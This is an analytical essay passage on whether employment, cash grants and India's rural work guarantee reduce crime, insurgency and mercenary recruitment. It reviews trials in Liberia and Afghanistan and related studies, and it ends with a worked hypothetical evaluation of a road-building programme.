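The second result concerns violence more directly. While the study was under way, war broke out next door in Côte d'Ivoire, and it offered paid work to Liberian mercenaries. Men in the programme showed less interest in taking it. A man can't tend a field in Liberia while he fights in another country, so the war would have cost him the whole of his farm income, whereas illicit tapping cost him only the hours it took. The same modest farm can therefore be a weak restraint on one kind of predation and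 a strong one on the other. (Interest in mercenary work is still some way short of going to war, and a fall in the first need not mean an equal fall in the second.)

Men who never received their capital and expected a cash payment later instead cut their illicit and mercenary activities the most. Higher earnings cannot easily explain this, since they had less to farm with than the others. A better explanation is that they had to be present to collect the money, whereas men who already had their tools could sell them, or leave them with a brother, and go off to fight. A future payment works much like the grant that a donor can take back after any attack, if the recipient believes that he would lose the payment by fighting.

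Blattman and Annan conclude that illicit and mercenary work respond to small changes in the returns to peaceful work, especially future and continuing returns, and that training without capital seems to do little. The comparison that supports the finding on future payments is less reliable than the main one if the men who missed out on capital differed from the rest in other ways. That finding also has the uncomfortable implication that a promised payment restrains a man only until he receives it.

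### Money already spent

One-off cash follows the opposite schedule, and two trials show its effects. *Reducing Crime and Violence* (Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan, 2017) reports the first, which took place in Monrovia, Liberia's capital, with 999 men aged 18 to 35 whom the researchers judged at high risk of crime and violence. The researchers drew lots to decide who would get eight weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy, which trains people to notice and change habits of thought and action, then drew lots again for grants of $200. Some men therefore got therapy, some cash, some both and some neither.

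Cash raised incomes and reduced crime at first, but the effect was gone within a year. The early fall in crime conflicts with the contest, where cash never reduced attacks. But players in the contest value every unit equally, while a man who steals to pay for dinner gains less from another theft once he has eaten. Cash that buys his dinner therefore gives him less reason to steal until it runs out.

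The second trial, conducted during the war in Afghanistan, is reported in Lyall, Zhou and Imai (2020), *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?* It studied 2,597 young people in and around Kandahar, in the south of the country. Their average age was 20, more than three-quarters had earned nothing after expenses in the previous month, and about half had fled fighting. The aid organisation Mercy Corps offered some of them a vocational course of three or six months, in subjects from tailoring to motorcycle repair. A separate lottery gave some of them a single payment of $75, roughly four months' wages for an unskilled man. Taliban fighters in the area generally earned $15 to $25 a month, and sometimes were not paid.

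For safety, the researchers asked about willingness to do things such as shelter Taliban fighters or report insurgents, not whether anyone had attacked government forces. Each respondent used a spinner that the interviewer could not see. It had a one-in-six chance of landing on an instruction to answer yes whatever the truth, and a one-in-six chance of landing on an instruction to answer no. Otherwise, the respondent was to answer truthfully. If 30% of a group answered yes, the true share would be (30 − 16.7)/66.7, or 20%, but nobody could tell which individuals had answered truthfully.

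Training had no detectable effect on support for either side and changed very little about how people spent their time. Eight months after the courses, graduates worked 1.13 more days a month than the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. That is about two hours a week, whereas a job in the earlier example had to take nearly 30 hours a week before it displaced any attack. The courses themselves took at most six hours a day, and Lyall and colleagues accept that a full-time insurgent might have managed to attend. The trial provides little evidence about whether a job can keep a man from fighting, because hardly anyone got one.

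Two weeks after the payment, people who got cash were 9.6 percentage points less willing to help the Taliban, relative to their willingness to help the government. They spent the money mostly on rent, food and education, and only about 4% put most of it into a business. Eight months later this effect had disappeared. Relative willingness to help the Taliban was 10.8 points higher among people who had received cash but no training than among people who had received neither.

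Lyall and colleagues are more hopeful about cash and training together, for which they report a fall of 16.7 points at eight months. That number is the effect of cash on people with training minus its effect on people without. Cash raised the outcome by 10.8 points among the untrained, so it must have lowered it by only about 6 points among the trained. Most of the reported fall therefore reflects the rise among the untrained. The published margins of error imply that the effect among the trained could be anywhere from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 3.

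(About a third of the participants did not come back for the last survey, too. The ones who left had slightly more possessions, and were more often students. The groups still looked alike on most measures.)

### A guarantee that people can fall back on

India's rural employment guarantee entitles every rural household to 100 days a year of manual public work at the minimum wage. Parliament passed the law in 2005, and the government introduced it in stages, starting with 200 districts in February 2006 and reaching the whole country by April 2008. Many of the poorest districts also had a Maoist insurgency.

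Before the guarantee, a bad monsoon meant more violence the following year. Fetzer reports in *Non-Technical Summary*, his account of his 2020 article, that this link disappeared once the scheme began. As this explanation requires, people use the scheme more when farming suffers. When the monsoon brings 1% less rain, farm output falls by 0.45% and participation rises by about the same percentage. Farm wages also no longer fell after poor rains, which helped labourers who never joined the scheme. In an interview that SabrangIndia reprinted, Fetzer says that conflict fell by up to 50% in the districts where farming depends most on rain.

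The work could not have kept many men too busy to fight, since in 2014–15 the average participating household got 40 days of it and only 6% got the full 100. The scheme mattered because it paid in the years when nothing else did. In the valley with two groups of farmers, one bad harvest made a surprise attack worth 473 and peace only 460. Guaranteed work worth more than 13 to each group would make peace the better choice again, as long as the work stopped if fighting started. In a normal year the same work would be worth less than ordinary farm labour, so few people would take it and the scheme would cost little.

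Fetzer argues that a guaranteed fallback has value even if nobody uses it, whereas temporary cash-for-work schemes may be gone by the next drought. As with the Liberians who were waiting for money, the future payment matters, and people have to believe in it. At the end of April 2018, the Indian government had yet to pay 57% of the guarantee scheme's wages.

Dasgupta, Gawande and Kapur (2017), in *(When) Do Anti-Poverty Programs Reduce Violence?*, also find a large long-run fall in Maoist violence, using reports in the local-language press. The fall came overwhelmingly in districts whose governments already had the capacity to run the scheme. This fits the idea that paid work reduced the violence, since a district that can't organise the work can't change anyone's income. It also fits other explanations, because a district that can run the scheme probably has better police too.

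### Projects that armed groups attack or tax

Programmes that bring wages, equipment and buildings to places where armed people live sometimes provoke attacks. In *Aid Under Fire* (2014), Benjamin Crost, Joseph Felter and Patrick Johnston compared Philippine municipalities just poor enough to qualify for a large village development programme with those just too rich. The municipalities that barely qualified had many more casualties, mostly from attacks that insurgents started.

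Crost and colleagues interpret these attacks as sabotage by insurgents who expected a successful project to reduce their local support. Thieves would want the project to go ahead so that they could take the money when it arrived, whereas saboteurs would do better to attack early, while officials are still planning it. The timing of attacks should therefore help to tell the two apart. Safer payments discourage thieves but make no difference to saboteurs.

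Khanna and Zimmermann (2017), in *Guns and butter?*, describe India's scheme as producing mainly drought protection and hardly anything that insurgents could seize or destroy. Wages are easier to take, though, and an armed group that controls a road can tax them without firing a shot. In Kandahar, cash recipients became more willing to donate to the Taliban, but a donation requested by an armed man can be hard to distinguish from a tax.

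### Explanations that do not involve pay

Violence may fall after a jobs programme for reasons unrelated to what a fighter would give up by fighting. The clearest example is India, where violence rose at first.

Khanna and Zimmermann used the order in which districts got the guarantee. Each state had a quota of districts, which the government filled with the poorest, so districts on either side of the cut-off were much alike except that one side had the scheme. In the year after it started, the scheme led to about 368 more violent incidents and 914 more deaths. The number of deaths looks too high to take literally, because the whole conflict caused 5,235 casualties between 2007 and 2013, about 750 a year, according to figures in the SabrangIndia interview.

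The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. The police started more of the attacks, and the insurgents suffered most of the extra losses. An earlier version, *Fighting Maoist violence with promises*, also reports that police captured more Maoists. Household incomes had hardly changed. Khanna and Zimmermann think the most likely explanation is that villagers who expected to benefit from the scheme told the police more about the insurgents, who then took revenge on civilians. Over time, better information should weaken the insurgents and reduce violence. Sustainable Security's *Development for Peace* (2017) credits the scheme with a dramatic reduction in the conflict.

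An evaluator who stopped after a year would have judged the scheme a failure, and one who looked only at the later fall might have attributed it to higher wages. Both findings can be right. Fetzer's result is also open to another reading. Khanna and Zimmermann cite work by Oliver Vanden Eynde in which Maoists attack more civilians after poor rains, to stop hungry people from selling information to the police. If that is why drought led to killing, a guaranteed wage would break the link by making villagers less desperate to inform, even if no fighter gave up fighting for a job.

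Lyall and colleagues offer a third kind of explanation for Kandahar, where people's opinions changed although their livelihoods barely did. They suggest that receiving two kinds of aid in succession convinced people that the government was competent enough to bring in foreign money. Local officials worked hard to get the credit, attending the opening sessions and handing out certificates. The idea is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after the trial and had not included it in the plan they filed beforehand. There is also less to explain if adding cash to training had an effect of only 6 points.

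In Monrovia, the therapy aimed to improve the men's self-control and change how they saw themselves. Therapy alone reduced crime and violence for a while. When cash followed therapy, the reduction was as much as 50% and lasted at least a year, according to Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan (2015), in *Sustainable Transformation for Youth in Liberia*. They suspect that the money gave the men longer to practise what they had learned. In *Cognitive Behavior Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over 10 Years* (2022), they report that ten years after the lottery, men who had received therapy, with or without cash, were about half as likely as the comparison group to engage in antisocial behaviour. This is remarkable for eight weeks of cheap treatment, and slightly puzzling, since the effect of therapy alone had seemed to fade in the first year. The programme gave nobody a job and $200 does not last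 a decade, so the fear of losing income from the programme does not explain the men's restraint.

These explanations make different predictions, and a trial can be built around the differences.

| Explanation | What else should change | A trial that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgone pay | Hours move out of fighting, and move back when the pay stops | Offer the same weekly pay for 10 hours of work and for 40 |
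| Information from civilians | Police start more attacks and capture more insurgents, and insurgents punish suspected informers | Offer the work to villagers who would never join the insurgents |
| Grievance or trust in government | Opinions change whether or not incomes do | Vary at random who receives credit for the programme |
| Self-control | Brawls fall along with robberies, and the change outlasts the money | Compare therapy without pay and pay without therapy |

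Lyall and colleagues propose the experiment on credit. The experiment on hours would be the most useful for the central question here. Two jobs with the same weekly pay should win the same gratitude and relieve the same hunger, so if only the job with longer hours reduces attacks, the time it takes up must be the reason. None of the trials above compared jobs in this way.

### What to look for in the data

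Income is the easiest thing to measure, but it is a poor guide to whether a man has stopped fighting. Survey interviewers should ask how many hours he spent on each activity in the past week, including at night and away from home, and they should visit in more than one season. A record of whether he was at work on the days when attacks took place, such as a site register, is better still.

The date of the survey can reverse the verdict.

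| Programme | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cash alone, Monrovia | Less crime | No effect within a year |
| Therapy then cash, Monrovia | Less crime and violence | Still lower after one year and after ten |
| Cash, Kandahar | Less willingness to help the Taliban after two weeks | More willingness after eight months, among people without training |
| Work guarantee, India | More violence in the first year | Large fall in the long run, where the state could run the scheme |

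If an effect disappears when payments stop, that suggests the pay itself was preventing attacks. The programme may still be worth funding, but the donor has to compare the cost of paying for longer with the harm the attacks would do. If the effect outlasts the payments, something else is probably sustaining it, such as a farm that still earns money or a change in the participants themselves.

Tracking only the participants is not enough, because a group that is not short of recruits (the possibility Berman and colleagues raised) can find replacements in the next village. A lottery among individuals in one town can therefore show a large effect on them while attacks in the town stay the same. It helps to choose whole villages by lottery and to count attacks in villages just outside the programme.

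Extortion is harder to detect, partly because it can make the other figures look good. A militia that gets a steady income from a project has little reason to attack it, so attacks can fall and wages rise while some of the programme's money goes to the militia. Investigators should ask workers privately how much they hand over on payday and to whom. If those payments rise with wages while attacks fall, the militia may have replaced attacks with extortion.

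### A road programme, assessed

Suppose a militia raids the villages of a poor district and charges tolls on its roads. A donor funds 39 weeks of road building that pays each worker $20 for a 40-hour week. Organisers list the 20 men most likely to fight in each of 60 villages, and a lottery then picks 30 villages where those men are offered the work. Of these 600 men, 450 accept. The job takes up half of the 80 hours a week a man could spend working or fighting, which by the earlier reckoning is enough to interfere with some attacks.

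The evaluators interview all 1,200 men in the sixth month, and again nine months after the last payday.

| Average per man per week | Offered work | Not offered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal work, month six | 34 hours | 16 hours | +18 |
| Pay from legal work, month six | $17 | $8 | +$9 |
| Time with the militia, month six | 9 hours | 15 hours | −6 |
| Legal work, nine months after the end | 19 hours | 16 hours | +3 |
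| Time with the militia, nine months after the end | 14 hours | 15 hours | −1 |

Income more than doubled, but the change in hours is better evidence of whether the job replaced fighting. Dividing the changes by the 75% acceptance rate gives 24 more hours of legal work and 8 fewer hours with the militia per week for each man who took the job. Two-thirds of the new work therefore came out of time when he was not fighting anyway. Still, across 450 men, the reduction in militia time is 3,600 hours a week, equivalent to 90 full-time fighters.

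The evaluators also count raids over the 39 weeks in each of the 60 villages and in its nearest neighbouring village outside the scheme.

| Raids in 39 weeks | Programme side | Comparison side |
|---|---|---|
| Villages in the lottery | 36 | 54 |
| Nearest villages outside it | 62 | 52 |
| Total | 98 | 106 |

Among the lottery villages, those with the programme had a third fewer raids than the comparison villages. But their neighbours had 10 more raids than the comparison villages' neighbours, so the net fall was 8 raids out of 106. That is too small to be sure of, because even if raids were independent of each other, chance could produce a difference of about 28 either way. The true effect could be anything from 36 fewer raids to 20 more.

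The militia may have paid for the extra fighters with tolls on the road workers. In private interviews, the workers say they pay it $5 each payday at a checkpoint, which comes to $2,250 a week, a quarter of the wage bill. If a full-time fighter costs $30 a week, the militia can hire 75 men with the tolls, replacing most of the 90 it lost.

If tips to the police, arrests and opinions of the government were the same on both sides, information and grievance are unlikely to explain why the men changed their behaviour. Lasting self-control is also an unlikely explanation, since the men went back to the militia when the wages ended. The job drew them away, and the militia used their pay to recruit someone else.

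The wages came to $351,000, or $19,500 for each raid prevented, counting only the lottery villages, and about $44,000 counting the neighbours as well. Neither figure allows for the value of the roads. On this evidence, the donor should not simply repeat the programme on a larger scale, because a larger wage bill would also mean larger tolls.

A second round could test two changes. One is to offer work in the neighbouring villages too, where the militia recruited its replacements. The other is to pay $15 a week and hold back $5, so that a man who stays to the end has $195 in an account he can draw on after the harvest. The men would carry less cash through the checkpoint, and a man who left to fight would forfeit the money held back. The donor should draw lots for each change separately and survey the men again after they have spent the $195.
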